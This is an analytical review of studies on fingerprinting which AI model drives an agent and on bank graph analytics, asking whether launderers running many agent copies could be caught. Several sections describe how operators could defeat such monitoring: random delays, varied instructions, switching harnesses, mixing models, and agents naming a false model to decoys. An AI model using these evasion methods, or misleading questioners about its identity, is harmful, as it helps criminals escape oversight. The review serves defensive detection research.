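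Yan and colleagues identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials with ten questions, and in 91.7% with five. Grok 4.5 was the hardest to identify, at 93.4% with ten questions, mainly because the method confused it with Grok 4.6. They had chosen their questions to separate the seven models they started with, but accuracy on the other 18 was almost as high, at 98.8%. In these tests they questioned the models directly. When seven of the models answered through four real agent harnesses, accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty.

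This is the best laboratory evidence for step 4. A model that picks the same arbitrary colour in 20 separate trials has a habit that its copies share and that unrelated people would be unlikely to reproduce. However, the researchers searched for questions that expose such habits. Moving money offers fewer free choices, because the payee and the amount are often fixed in advance. No humans took the test, so a bank can't use it to estimate how many of its human customers would answer like a particular model.

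Asking an agent which model it runs on is less reliable. Yan and colleagues asked each of the 25 models ten times, and only 8% of the answers named the exact model. All ten answers from Claude-Sonnet-5 named GPT-5.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) make some use of what agents say about themselves. They built decoy services that appear to hold valuable credentials and release them only to an agent that supplies certain information. One decoy requires the agent to state which model it uses and to write some text with each request. The defender sees only the requests and commands that reach the decoy, not the agent's reasoning or its computer.

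If the agent gives a plausible model name, the system accepts it. Otherwise it breaks the agent's writing into short sequences and picks the known model whose writing typically has the most similar mix. This combination identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases on two decoys. The researchers tested the writing classifier on harnesses or types of task it had not trained on, a stricter test than most of the others here. But the 90% to 92% includes cases in which the agent gave its name, so it doesn't measure similarity in writing alone. Agents in a harness may be better than bare models at naming themselves because they can look up their own settings. In one recorded example, the agent supplied what looks like a line from a configuration file.

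Pasquini and colleagues rate each piece of information they request by its "discriminative power", which is the total variation distance between two agent set-ups' answers, averaged over pairs of set-ups. It is 0 if every set-up answers the same way and 1 if no two set-ups ever give the same answer. Based on the 20 trials, the rainbow question would score 1 for GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 0 for GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5. Most fields on an ordinary bank form would probably score low because they ask for facts, such as a name and an address, that depend more on the account holder than on the model.

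The decoys also test the harness by measuring how long it waits for a slow command and checking whether it runs several commands at once and whether it hides passwords from the model. If an agent tries to log in with a row of asterisks, its harness has probably masked the real password. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, these checks identified the right one in 92% of runs. If the operator has an unusual harness, identifying it could be more useful to a bank than knowing the model's name.

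### When the observer runs the harness

The observer in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sees far more. This observer is a customer who suspects that an AI provider has secretly substituted a different model, and who runs test tasks on a computer the customer controls. The tasks are three pairs of programming problems, which examine whether the model checks its own edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the written specification contradicts the tests. The harness records every message, command and file change.

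The researchers tested 24 models in three coding harnesses and collected separate reference data for each harness. Accuracy was between 91.4% and 98.9%, depending on the harness. The result supports the idea that models have their own working habits, which show in how they do a job as well as in what they produce. But it is of little practical use to a bank, which never gets this view of a customer's agent. Police who seized a launderer's computer might get it, but they could presumably find the model's name in the settings anyway.

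### Models missing from the reference data

All the results so far come from closed-set tests, in which the right answer is always one of the candidates. But an operator might use a new or privately modified model, and a useful classifier would then have to output "none of these".

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the classifier could recognise a model as unfamiliar by leaving one model at a time out of its training. They measured the probability that it would rate a random session from the missing model as more unfamiliar than a random session from a known one, so 50% is no better than chance. Most models scored above 60%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 84%. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had seen examples of it, scored below 50% on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier apparently mistook its sessions for those of models it knew.

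Researchers who gave the agent their own tasks or questions got better results. Yan and colleagues tested 20 known models and five unknown ones. Using 30 of the preference questions, they rejected 90% of the unknown models' attempts while still naming known models correctly 95% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though their unknown models were close relatives of the known ones.

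A bank could look for groups of accounts that behave alike without identifying the model behind them. This would fit the counterargument better and would also work for a private model. These experiments used classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they don't show how well such grouping would work.

### From a model to an operator

In each experiment, the research team operated all the agents, so the classifiers could not learn how one operator's agents differ from another's.

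A better test of the counterargument would have many operators run the same model in the same harness, each with their own instructions and purposes. Researchers could then measure how much more alike two sessions are when they share an operator, which would give the likelihood ratio the argument depends on. There is some reason to expect a ratio above 1, because Lugoloobi and colleagues found that rewriting the instructions changed a model's behaviour enough to confuse their classifier. Operators who write their own instructions might therefore produce distinctive sessions. But honest customers who use a commercial assistant unmodified would mostly share the vendor's instructions, so a launderer using the same assistant could be hard to distinguish from them.

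The tests also give little evidence of how often a classifier would mistake a person for an agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that another system has already established that the session is automated, and their data include no human traffic. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria did include people, but they tested on only a fifth of the sessions, which included about 109 human ones. A classifier that made no errors on 109 sessions could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. Among 900,000 customers who do their own banking, that would produce about 25,000 false matches, compared with the 200 accounts that the operator controls in the earlier example. The participants were also undergraduates at one university, which is a narrow sample. A customer whose password manager fills in a form, for instance, enters text without typing it, as several of the agents do.

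### What a bank would be able to see

None of these experiments used bank accounts or payments. A bank would have access to some of the same signals, but only at certain points in an account's life.

| Signal | Tested by | Where a bank might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, scrolling and pauses | Lugoloobi and colleagues | Its website and, in a different form, its app |
| Typing rhythm, mouse movement and browser settings | Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria | Mainly its website |
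| Answers to preference questions | Yan and colleagues | Onboarding or a security check, if it adds the questions |
| Style of writing and stated model name | Pasquini and colleagues | Onboarding forms and messages to customer support |
| Full record of commands and file changes | Wang, Xie and colleagues | Nowhere |

A bank's website is the closest match to the experiments, because the bank can record the same events there as the researchers did. Customers tap and swipe in a phone app instead of using a mouse, so a bank would have to collect new examples and might get different results. An agent that sends instructions directly from one program to another, without opening a page, would leave no clicks. Some agents already imitate human typing and clicking, according to reporting relayed by Jones Walker, but the seven products in the laboratory did little of this.

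Onboarding, when a customer opens an account, gives the bank its best chance to ask for answers that might reveal an AI model. The bank can require written answers, add questions and take its time, and no criminal money has arrived yet. But this only works if an agent opens the account. Many mule accounts belong to real people who opened them in person or on their own phones and later sold or lent them. The bank would then have recorded the human's behaviour at onboarding, and would see the agent's only after the account changed hands. A sudden change in how someone uses an account could be a useful warning, though these studies didn't test for such a change.

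The payment record contains much less. It typically shows the amount, the time, the two accounts and perhaps a short reference, but not the clicks that produced the payment. It is also what the receiving bank gets. Most pairs of the operator's 200 accounts are held at different banks, and unless those banks share their session data, they have little besides payments to compare. An agent might still prefer certain times of day, ways of dividing a sum or wordings of a reference. The preference questions make that plausible, but these experiments did not measure payments, and the operator's instructions may determine most of those choices.

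## Laboratory tests of varied and randomised behaviour

Nobody in the experiments described so far was trying to avoid recognition. An operator with something to hide might make its copies behave differently, which is the main reply to the counterargument. Several research groups have measured how much similarity remains when the timing of an agent's actions, its instructions, its harness or the model itself changes. A detector trained before such a change often fails. It usually works again once its builders have examples of the new behaviour, but a bank may struggle to get them.

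### Random delays

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a classifier that recognised models mainly by their timing, so they tested whether adding pauses of random length between an agent's actions would hide the model. The classifier, trained on ordinary sessions, became much less accurate as the pauses grew. When they retrained it on sessions with pauses, it regained most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks.

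Random delays blur differences in timing without removing them. Suppose one model pauses for 4 seconds on average and another for 8. If software adds a random delay of between 0 and 5 seconds to every pause, the averages rise to 6.5 and 10.5 seconds. A classifier trained on the original sessions would misclassify the first model as the second, because 6.5 is closer to 8 than to 4. But the averages are still 4 seconds apart, and a retrained classifier can use that difference. The randomness hardly matters over a long session, since the average of 100 such delays will rarely differ from the expected 2.5 seconds by more than 0.3.

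The classifier can also use clues other than timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to its decisions before and after retraining it on sessions with five-second delays. The retrained classifier relied less on timing and more on how widely the clicks were scattered, how many of them landed on links, and how many keypresses were keys such as Enter and Tab instead of letters. It also used the remaining variation in timing.

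In a separate test with three models, the classifier scored between 70% and 74% without timing information, compared with 33% for guessing. An operator who managed to remove every trace of timing would therefore still leave a fairly clear pattern, at least when there are only three candidate models.

### New instructions and new harnesses

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried to suppress the models' habits by giving them a fixed routine. They told four models that were shopping on Amazon to start with one short search, look through the results in order, check the product pages and stop once they had chosen. This reduced the score of a classifier trained on sessions with the original instructions from 91.7% to 44.3%, where guessing would give 25%. After retraining on sessions with the routine, the classifier scored 95.5%, slightly more than at the start. A classifier trained on both kinds of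 session scored 89% on those with the original instructions and 91% on those with the routine.

The models' behaviour had moved away from what the classifier had been trained on, but the models were no harder to tell apart. The routine worked only as far as the models followed it, and the researchers did not test a harness that enforced it.

This experiment tried to make different models behave alike. A launderer would instead want copies of one model to behave differently, and might try giving each copy its own instructions. The experiment doesn't measure how well that would work, but the fall to 44.3% suggests that instructions strongly affect visible behaviour. Two accounts running the same model under different instructions may therefore not look much alike to a bank.

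Changing the harness lowers the classifier's score more. The researchers ran six models in two harnesses. One showed the model only screenshots, and the other also supplied the text of the page. The classifier scored between 80% and 83% when it was trained and tested on the same harness, but between 10% and 21% when it was trained on one and tested on the other. Guessing would score 17%. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the score back up to between 74% and 81%.

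This recovery doesn't prove that a model behaves in a recognisably similar way in both harnesses. The classifier was trained on sessions labelled by model, so it may have learned two separate patterns for each one. A bank that groups similar accounts without labels wouldn't know that the two patterns belong together, and might treat an operator who uses two harnesses as two unrelated groups.

Splitting the accounts between two harnesses would reduce the operator's losses only slightly. In the earlier example with independent catches, the operator lost 139 of the 200 accounts. If each harness runs 100 accounts and no links cross between them, the expected loss falls to 123, because monitoring will probably catch at least one account in each half. The loss would fall much further with many small groups, but each group would need its own harness.

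### Where a bank would get its examples

Retraining worked in all of these tests because the researchers had produced the altered behaviour themselves and knew which model was behind each session. Retraining took few examples, with about 50 sessions per model nearly enough on most sets of tasks.

A bank could produce such examples for a commercial assistant, but not for a private harness with secret instructions. For a private harness, it would first have to confirm that some accounts belonged to the operator, then use the records of their sessions. Collecting 50 sessions might mean confirming several accounts, and by then the operator could have changed the harness again. Lugoloobi and colleagues accept that an observer may need more data if the routine is private or frequently changed.

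The bank could instead train its classifier on many kinds of variation in advance. The classifier trained on both sets of instructions lost little accuracy, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether training on many variations helps a classifier with one it has not seen.

A private harness is also risky for the operator, because a bank that learns to recognise it will find few honest customers using it.

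### Preferences and random choices

Answers to preference questions identify a model more reliably across harnesses than browsing habits do. Yan and colleagues achieved 94% accuracy across four harnesses with ten answers, using a single set of reference answers. The worst result was 67%, for Claude-Sonnet-5 in a harness called OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, which the researchers think may have shifted the model's choices. With thirty answers, accuracy for that combination rose to 96.5%.

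The task around the questions can also change individual answers. When the model MiniMax-M3 had to choose a museum exhibit during a neutral task, it most often picked the dinosaur (24 times out of 51). During a task about flights, it picked something related to space nine times out of ten. But accuracy over ten questions fell by less than one percentage point on average, because the other answers mostly stayed the same.

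Raising the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random, reduced accuracy over five questions by only 2.7 points. Yan and colleagues recognise that agents might refuse to answer or give misleading answers, and suggest hiding the questions among genuine CAPTCHA puzzles, but they did not test this. An agent that gave a plausible false name would get past the decoys built by Pasquini and colleagues, leaving its writing style as the main clue to its model.

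Such stable preferences suggest that language models may be poor at choosing at random. At least four models each gave the same answer in all 20 trials. If a model were equally likely to pick any of the seven colours of the rainbow, its chance of doing this would be 1 in 7¹⁹, or about 1 in 11 quadrillion. This evidence is only indirect, because the question asked for a choice but didn't say that it should be random.

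Models can also be bad at matching a stated frequency. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, used a language model to simulate 100 Telegram channels. They wanted about 10% of posts to be messages forwarded from other channels, as in the real data, but small changes in the prompt's wording moved the rate between 2% and 24%. The simulated channels also wrote too much about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, which made up 40% of simulated posts in one test period but 19% of real ones. When the prompt stated each channel's usual share, the figure was still 42%.

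The researchers controlled the forwarding rate by having ordinary software draw the number of forwards at random, so the model chose only which messages to forward. A launderer's harness could use a random number generator too, so the models' weakness helps a bank only if the operator leaves the variation to the models. But software can vary only what its programmer thought of varying. In the experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, ordinary software generated the delays, but the models could still be identified by their clicks.

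### Mixing different models

An operator could also run different accounts on different models. This would defeat a search for accounts that share a model, but it may not make the accounts behave independently.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in a share's recent price trend, its volatility, analysts' views and the gap between its price and its true value. They averaged five responses from each model to each scenario. Any competent trader would tend to buy underpriced shares, so the researchers used a linear regression to remove each model's response to the price gap. They then measured how closely the remaining behaviour was correlated within each of the 21 pairs of models.

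Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same provider together explained 47% or 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on which benchmark measured capability. Having the same provider made no significant difference by itself.

If models acted independently, their quirks would average out in a large group. Ross and colleagues give a formula for how much variance remains when the quirks are correlated:

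variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not, so it sets a floor. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. An average over seven models would have a variance of about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. By this measure, the seven models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

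Accounts may still behave alike when an operator mixes models, but this doesn't help a bank much, because unrelated agents share the same likeness. Ross and colleagues divide a model's remaining behaviour into a part shared within its model family, a part shared by all agents in the same environment, and noise. Suppose these account for 30%, 40% and 30% of the variance. Two copies of one model then have a correlation of 0.7, while two agents from different families have a correlation of 0.4, whether they work for the same launderer or for unrelated customers. Mixing families therefore lowers the correlation between accounts on different models to the level found between unrelated agents, and the bank loses the part shared within a family, which might have made the network stand out.

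The size of the effect is uncertain. The regression removed only the response to the price gap, so the researchers counted it as similarity when two models both sold because analysts were gloomy. Human traders might have reacted the same way, but none took part. Averaging five responses also removed much of each model's random variation, so single decisions would probably be less correlated. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

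Wang and Saxena report that models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google each sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. The models did the same with a real hoax, a press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. A human comparison matters here because the hoax also fooled the market in 2000, wiping $2.2 billion off Emulex's value in 16 minutes.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is working on a related comparison called *Project Logos*. A poster for the project describes a simulated market in which researchers compare language-model trading agents with agents that follow simple rules, partly to identify what drives correlated behaviour. The poster contains no results. Rule-following agents are a different baseline from human traders, but they would help show how much of the correlation comes from the market itself.

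The correlations are compatible with the near-perfect accuracy of Yan and colleagues, who had searched for questions on which models disagree. They also tested five questions that their method ranked lowest, for which all seven models had suggested the same possible answers. Before any refinement, one answer to such a question identified the right model out of seven only 30% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Models can therefore resemble each other in most decisions and still be easy to tell apart on a few well-chosen ones, but a bank that only watches payments can't choose which decisions it sees.

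### Coordinated accounts on social media

Research on influence campaigns comes closer to a bank's problem, because these campaigns use many accounts that are made to look unconnected. Detectors in this research aim to find the connections between accounts and don't need to identify which model wrote the posts.

Language models have made bots harder to detect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite BotSim, an earlier simulation of a botnet run by language models, in which detectors trained on traditional bots lost accuracy. In their own study, they inserted artificial campaigns into real Telegram data from up to 195 channels. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, all written by a language model. Each of these channels published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus posts promoting an invented story.

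Each detector's score is how often it ranked a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that looks for identical text scored 100% when the campaign channels copied each other, but between 36% and 53% when each used its own wording. A detector that looks for simultaneous posts fell from at least 95% to between 42% and 54% when the campaign channels spread their posts over six hours.

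A detector that compares the meaning of posts performed much better. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for channels that publish very similar posts within six hours of each other. When each channel promoted the story four times a day, the detector scored 100%, even when half of the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. The channels could vary their wording but still had to tell the same story. Mule accounts are similarly constrained because they must still pass the money on.

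The detector had more trouble with quiet campaigns. When each channel promoted a vague story only once a day, the detector still scored 87% or 94%, depending on the writing style. But on average, no more than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the harder of the two cases, it had to wrongly flag 17% of the ordinary channels to find 80% of the campaign's. A bank with the same error rates and a million customers would flag about 170,000 innocent accounts to find 160 of the operator's 200. The ordinary channels most likely to be flagged were those whose output resembled other channels', such as those that relay the same news agencies.

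A launderer who copied the quiet campaigns would pay for it by moving less money through each account.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test against a simulated background. A language model wrote 100 of the 120 ordinary channels, and the other 20 replayed real messages. The meaning-based detector scored only about 60% on a type of campaign that it had found perfectly in the real data. To find 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. The typical similarity score of an ordinary channel was about 40 times higher in the simulation (6.1) than in the real data (0.14). The campaign channels also published about four times as much cover material as before, which probably explains a smaller part of the decline.

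This is the best experimental support for the second reply to the counterargument, that similarity will stop being suspicious once honest customers use agents too. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because the same model wrote for all 100 channels, and the channels reacted to the same news and had no long-term memory. Bank customers would use several models for different tasks. But if their agents became even somewhat more alike, a search based on similarity would return many more innocent people.

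Another simulation supports the counterargument by suggesting that working towards a common goal leaves its own traces. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 language-model agents on a simulated social network. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In the loosest arrangement, the ten shared a goal but didn't know who their allies were. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, on a scale where 1 means practically identical, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary users. They also tended to re-share the same posts, with an overlap of 0.28 compared with 0.11.

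Closer cooperation made the traces stronger. When the agents knew their allies and could vote on a strategy every five rounds, the similarity of their posts rose to 0.91 and the overlap in their re-sharing to 0.35. The ten agents directed 82% of their re-shares at each other even without knowing their allies, and 96% once they knew them.

All 50 were language-model agents, so that fact alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups. The experiment therefore comes closest so far to measuring the similarity that comes from a shared operator, but the measurement is weak. The ten agents had instructions to promote the same hashtag, which would make anybody's posts more alike, while the ordinary users included both supporters and opponents of the campaign. The ten also had no instructions to hide their connection.

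Orlando and colleagues chose their measures from studies of real influence campaigns, in which people and simpler bots had left the same kinds of traces. A laundering network that sends money between its own accounts would leave links between them whether people or AI agents ran it. Banks can look for those links, but that is no reason to expect copies of a model to be easier to catch than a human crew.

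## Tests of graph analytics on payment data

A bank can link two accounts because one paid the other, because they shared a device or other equipment, or because they behaved alike. The counterargument is about shared equipment and similar behavior, but the main tests of graph analytics use payments, so they can't show whether copies of a model are easier to catch than people. They do give some idea of how often a bank would catch the first account that link analysis needs as a starting point, and how much the bank benefits when launderers repeat a pattern it has seen before.

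### Patterns in a small payment network

Suppose account A sends $3,000 each to B, C and D, and all three send the money on to E. A's payments form a fan-out, and the payments into E form a fan-in. Together they make a scatter-gather pattern. If E then sent money back to A, the payments would also form cycles, such as A to B to E to A.

Scatter-gather is typical of smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into smaller payments through many accounts. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, score how closely the payments around an account match this pattern. The simpler version of their method ignores the direction of payments. It sorts the accounts near A into direct contacts (B, C and D) and contacts of contacts (here only E). With a single outer account, the score is:

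score = share of direct contacts with a link to the outer account − share of possible links among direct contacts that exist

In the example this is 3/3 − 0/3, or 1, the maximum. If B also paid C, one of the three possible links among the direct contacts would exist, and the score would fall to 0.67. When there are several outer accounts, links among them also lower the score.

An investigator can easily see why an account scored highly. But a simple chain, in which A pays B and B pays E, also matches the pattern and is often legitimate. Deprez and colleagues therefore suggest feeding the scores of an account and its neighbours into decision trees, which can learn to ignore such chains.

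Launderers' accounts also make ordinary payments, which make the laundering pattern harder to detect. In the larger of the two public simulated datasets that Deprez and colleagues used, 6.3% of about 2 million accounts took part in at least one laundering payment, but laundering made up more than half of the payments for only about 40 accounts. To keep the calculation manageable, the method also has to divide a large graph into communities and discard the payments between them, which can split a laundering pattern.

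### How a graph neural network uses the links

A graph neural network learns patterns from labelled examples, so nobody has to specify them in advance. The version that Shahbazi and colleagues tested starts with 14 numbers for each account, such as how many payments it made and received and their average size. It has another 11 for each payment, including the amount and the time of day. The network then updates each account's numbers using those of its neighbours. In simplified form, the update for account i is:

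new hᵢ = f(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers for neighbour j, αᵢⱼ is the weight the network gives that neighbour, W is a table of multipliers that mixes the numbers, and f replaces negative results with zero. The network learns from the examples which weights and multipliers work best. Each additional update brings in information from one payment further away.

Suppose that information in the small network travels only in the direction of the payments. After two updates, E's numbers reflect A's. But the neural network assesses A's payment to B using the numbers for A and B, neither of which contains any information about E. If information also travels backwards, B's numbers can reflect that C and D paid E too.

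Shahbazi and colleagues tested a network with backward updates and two smaller changes. They used a simulated dataset of 5 million payments, 0.1% of which were laundering, and tested on later payments than those used in training. Compared with a network that had only forward updates and the same number of layers, precision rose from 39% to 64% and recall from 42% to 70%. The improved network caught about 1,460 of the 2,094 laundering payments in the test and raised about 830 false alarms among 1.2 million legitimate ones. Shahbazi and colleagues report an F1 score of 68.4%, although the usual formula gives 66.7% for that precision and recall.

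Using the graph did not always improve results. XGBoost received the same facts about each payment and its two accounts, but no information from the rest of the graph. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 38%, compared with 34% for the forward-only network and 65% for the improved one.

A bank that flags one payment will want to find the rest of the laundering ring. The researchers identified the nearby payments that most influenced the network's decision and compared them with the payments that belonged to the same ring. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of payments on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 21%, compared with 1% for payments chosen at random. The influential payments would therefore give an investigator some useful leads, but nowhere near a full list.

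### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes Project Hertha, a larger simulation that the hub ran with the Bank of England. The project tested whether the operator of a payment system, which handles payments between many banks, could help each bank find launderers. The Paypers covered the results in June 2025 in *BIS and BoE test AI to spot financial crime in retail payments*.

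The team simulated a year of payments modelled on the United Kingdom, with 1.8 million personal accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. They added 2,000 laundering schemes based on ten patterns they wrote with expert advice. About 1% of accounts took part in a scheme. Each simulated bank had all the data on its own customers. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a pseudonym for each side, with no data on devices.

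The researchers trained their models on seven of the patterns and held back the other three to serve as new ones. Every model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The table shows the share of illicit accounts that each arrangement found.

| Patterns | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
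| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

In the project, banks found 12% more illicit accounts with the payment system's help, and 26% more when the patterns were new. These are relative increases. The share of illicit accounts found rose by five percentage points overall and by eight for new patterns. The help was most valuable against schemes that used many accounts at several banks, as the operator in the earlier example did with its 200 accounts.

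These results came from XGBoost, not a graph neural network. A deep-learning model was better at recognising new patterns. With the payment system's help, its average precision on them was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for XGBoost. The two were almost equal on familiar patterns.

If copies of a model keep repeating a pattern that banks have already confirmed, they resemble the launderers who used familiar patterns. Banks alone caught 52% of those launderers, compared with 33% of those who used new patterns, so repetition would make the copies easier to catch. However, the new patterns may have been harder to detect for other reasons. They also weren't entirely new. One had the same basic shape as a familiar pattern, and the team had given familiar and new patterns some of the same warning signs, such as large cash deposits and sudden changes in behaviour. Launderers who did something more different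 might escape more often than those in the table.

The models depended heavily on labelled examples. A model that had none found 6% of the illicit accounts in the payment system's data, and between 92% and 95% of the accounts it flagged were innocent. The trained model found 39%. This suggests that banks would find it difficult to start looking for copies without a confirmed case. Copies might still be detectable without labels, because they would form a group of similar accounts, and the model without labels looked only for unusual ones.

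Once a bank has labelled examples, it can find reliable starting points for link analysis. Only 5% of the 500 accounts that the payment system rated riskiest were innocent. When the system flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent. A bank that planned to trace a network from the first accounts it identified might prefer the shorter list. Hertha did not test this tracing, which the BIS Innovation Hub lists as a topic for further research, so the project gives no estimate of r, the share of an operator's remaining accounts that link analysis would find.

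### Flagged groups at Alipay

In *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025) searched real payments for scatter-gather patterns that crossed between two institutions, the Chinese payment platform Alipay and E-Commerce Bank. The records covered more than 200 million accounts, of which 49 million remained after the researchers filtered out irrelevant data.

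Suppose A has an account at Alipay and E has one at the bank. Alipay traces A's money forwards and lists the transfers that could have carried it to the bank. The bank traces E's money backwards and lists the transfers that could have brought it from Alipay. If each list has ten transfers and eight appear on both, the lists contain 12 different transfers, so the Jaccard index is 8/12, or 67%. Such a large overlap suggests that A's money reached E by many routes.

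The institutions can compare lists without revealing them. Both apply the same scrambling function to every transfer on a list and keep only the smallest result. The probability that two lists have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard index, so the institutions can estimate the overlap by repeating this with many functions. They exchange the results as a Bloom filter, a compressed form that lets them check whether a value is probably present but doesn't list the values.

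Tian and colleagues picked 100 of the flagged groups at random and checked them against accounts already reported as illegal. They counted 59 as laundering groups because more than half of the accounts in each were illicit. Another 39 groups contained at least one illicit account. They judged that the remaining two were not laundering groups.

The 59 groups are strong evidence, because chance would hardly ever bring so many illicit accounts together. The 39 groups are much weaker evidence, because a large group may well contain one illicit account by chance. If, for illustration, 1% of all accounts were illicit, a random group of 50 would have a 39% chance of containing at least one.

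The test gives no recall figure, so it is unclear how many laundering groups the method missed. It also relied on accounts that existing controls had already caught, so the method may be better at finding networks that the institutions partly knew about than at finding others. The unreported accounts in the 59 groups could belong to undetected launderers or to innocent customers who happened to deal with launderers.

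Even so, the result supports link analysis. If a bank had started from one reported account in any of the 59 groups and looked at the others, most of them would have been illicit.

### What banks gain by working together

An earlier BIS project, Aurora, produced a far larger gain than Hertha. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, joint analysis could make detection three times as accurate and reduce false positives by 80%. But Aurora compared joint analysis with banks working separately and using fixed rules, so some of the gain probably came from better models rather than shared information. Hertha used equivalent models for the banks and the payment system, which makes it a better guide to the value of the extra data.

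Banks can also cooperate through federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own customers' data and the banks then average the models' parameters, so no customer records leave the bank. Östman and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated institutions and found that most types of model improved only slightly as more institutions joined. Models trained on pooled data from all the institutions reached an average precision of about 15% with only 60% of the labels, while the federated models did worse even with all the labels.

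Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, claiming that federated learning can match the gains from pooled data. They analysed 1.4 million transactions across seven markets. Their system gives each bank some summary information about the wider network, which may explain why it did better than plain averaging. The system had a false positive rate of 6.0% and a false negative rate of 5.5%. If 1% of transactions were illicit, it would still raise about six false alarms for every correct alarm.

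Federated learning could partly support the counterargument. If copies behave alike at every bank, a model trained on confirmed cases at one bank could help the others recognise them, even when no payment connects the accounts. However, averaging the banks' models does not reveal which accounts at different banks belong together.

To find those connections, Zheng and colleagues start from one suspicious account and use personalised PageRank. This method ranks accounts by how often a walker would visit them if it followed payments at random and regularly jumped back to the start. The accounts with the most routes to the suspicious one rank highest. When the researchers added information from other banks, the method found more illicit accounts while flagging fewer accounts overall, and precision rose by 60%. This fits the earlier calculation that link analysis works much better when banks cooperate.

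### Repetition among human launderers

*The Shape of Deceit* (Butvinik, Yakobi and colleagues, 2025) argues that human laundering is itself repetitive and that banks are wrong to search mainly for unusual customers. This is a reason to doubt the counterargument's contrast between uniform copies and varied humans, but the paper is a conceptual argument and contains no data.

Butvinik and colleagues think launderers repeat the purpose of their payments, while the shape of the network may change. In the small network, A's money reached E through three accounts side by side. It could also have passed down a line from A to B to C to D to E. The two routes form different graphs, but both move the money to E and make its origin harder to trace. Payments with different purposes can also form the same shape. A payment from one company to another through an individual might be ordinary business, while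 a payment between two individuals through a shell company might be laundering. Butvinik and colleagues use the word "fragility" for the way a small change like this can turn a criminal pattern into an innocent one.

If they are right, step 7 of the counterargument is weaker. Existing estimates of leakage would already cover launderers who repeat themselves, and banks miss most of those launderers. Copies of a model might repeat themselves more than humans do, but a bank that overlooks repetition by humans could also overlook it in copies.

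Some contrast between copies and human launderers remains, because the laboratory experiments measured a different kind of likeness. Copies of a model share habits of timing, clicking and wording, and Butvinik and colleagues give no reason to think that unrelated human launderers do. Humans may therefore route money much as copies do but operate their accounts less uniformly. If so, the copies' likeness would be of little use to a bank that sees only payments, but could be more useful to a bank that also records sessions.

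The argument also applies to randomisation, because a bank that could detect a scheme's purpose would catch launderers however much they varied the details. Butvinik and colleagues propose comparing patterns by a "conceptual distance" based on the roles of the accounts, the flow of money, the types of transaction and the countries involved, but they give no formula for it and don't test it.

Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Tian and colleagues report that real laundering groups were much more intricate than the standard patterns and often combined several of them, so any repetition was not obvious from their shape. Hertha's models detected about a third of the accounts in patterns they had not been trained on, which suggests that different schemes have something in common. However, the team reused warning signs across patterns, which could also explain that result.

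### Simulated launderers and incomplete labels

Researchers have to choose between simulated and real payment data, and both are imperfect. In a simulation they know who every launderer is, but only because they wrote the launderers' behaviour themselves. Real data include payments by actual launderers, but the labels cover only those who have been caught.

Results on simulated data depend heavily on the simulator. Tian and colleagues tested a simple scatter-gather search, with all the data in one place, on four simulated datasets. Its precision was about 86% on both datasets from one simulator, but 52% and 3% on the two from another. Östman and colleagues built a simulator that lets users choose how much laundering payments differ in size from ordinary ones. For their experiments, they chose settings intended to make 98% of a basic detector's alerts false. They therefore partly chose how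 difficult the task was, and accuracy on such data is a poor guide to accuracy at a real bank.

A model trained on labels from past detections learns to find the kinds of launderer that banks already catch, so at first it might miss AI agents that laundered money in an unfamiliar way.

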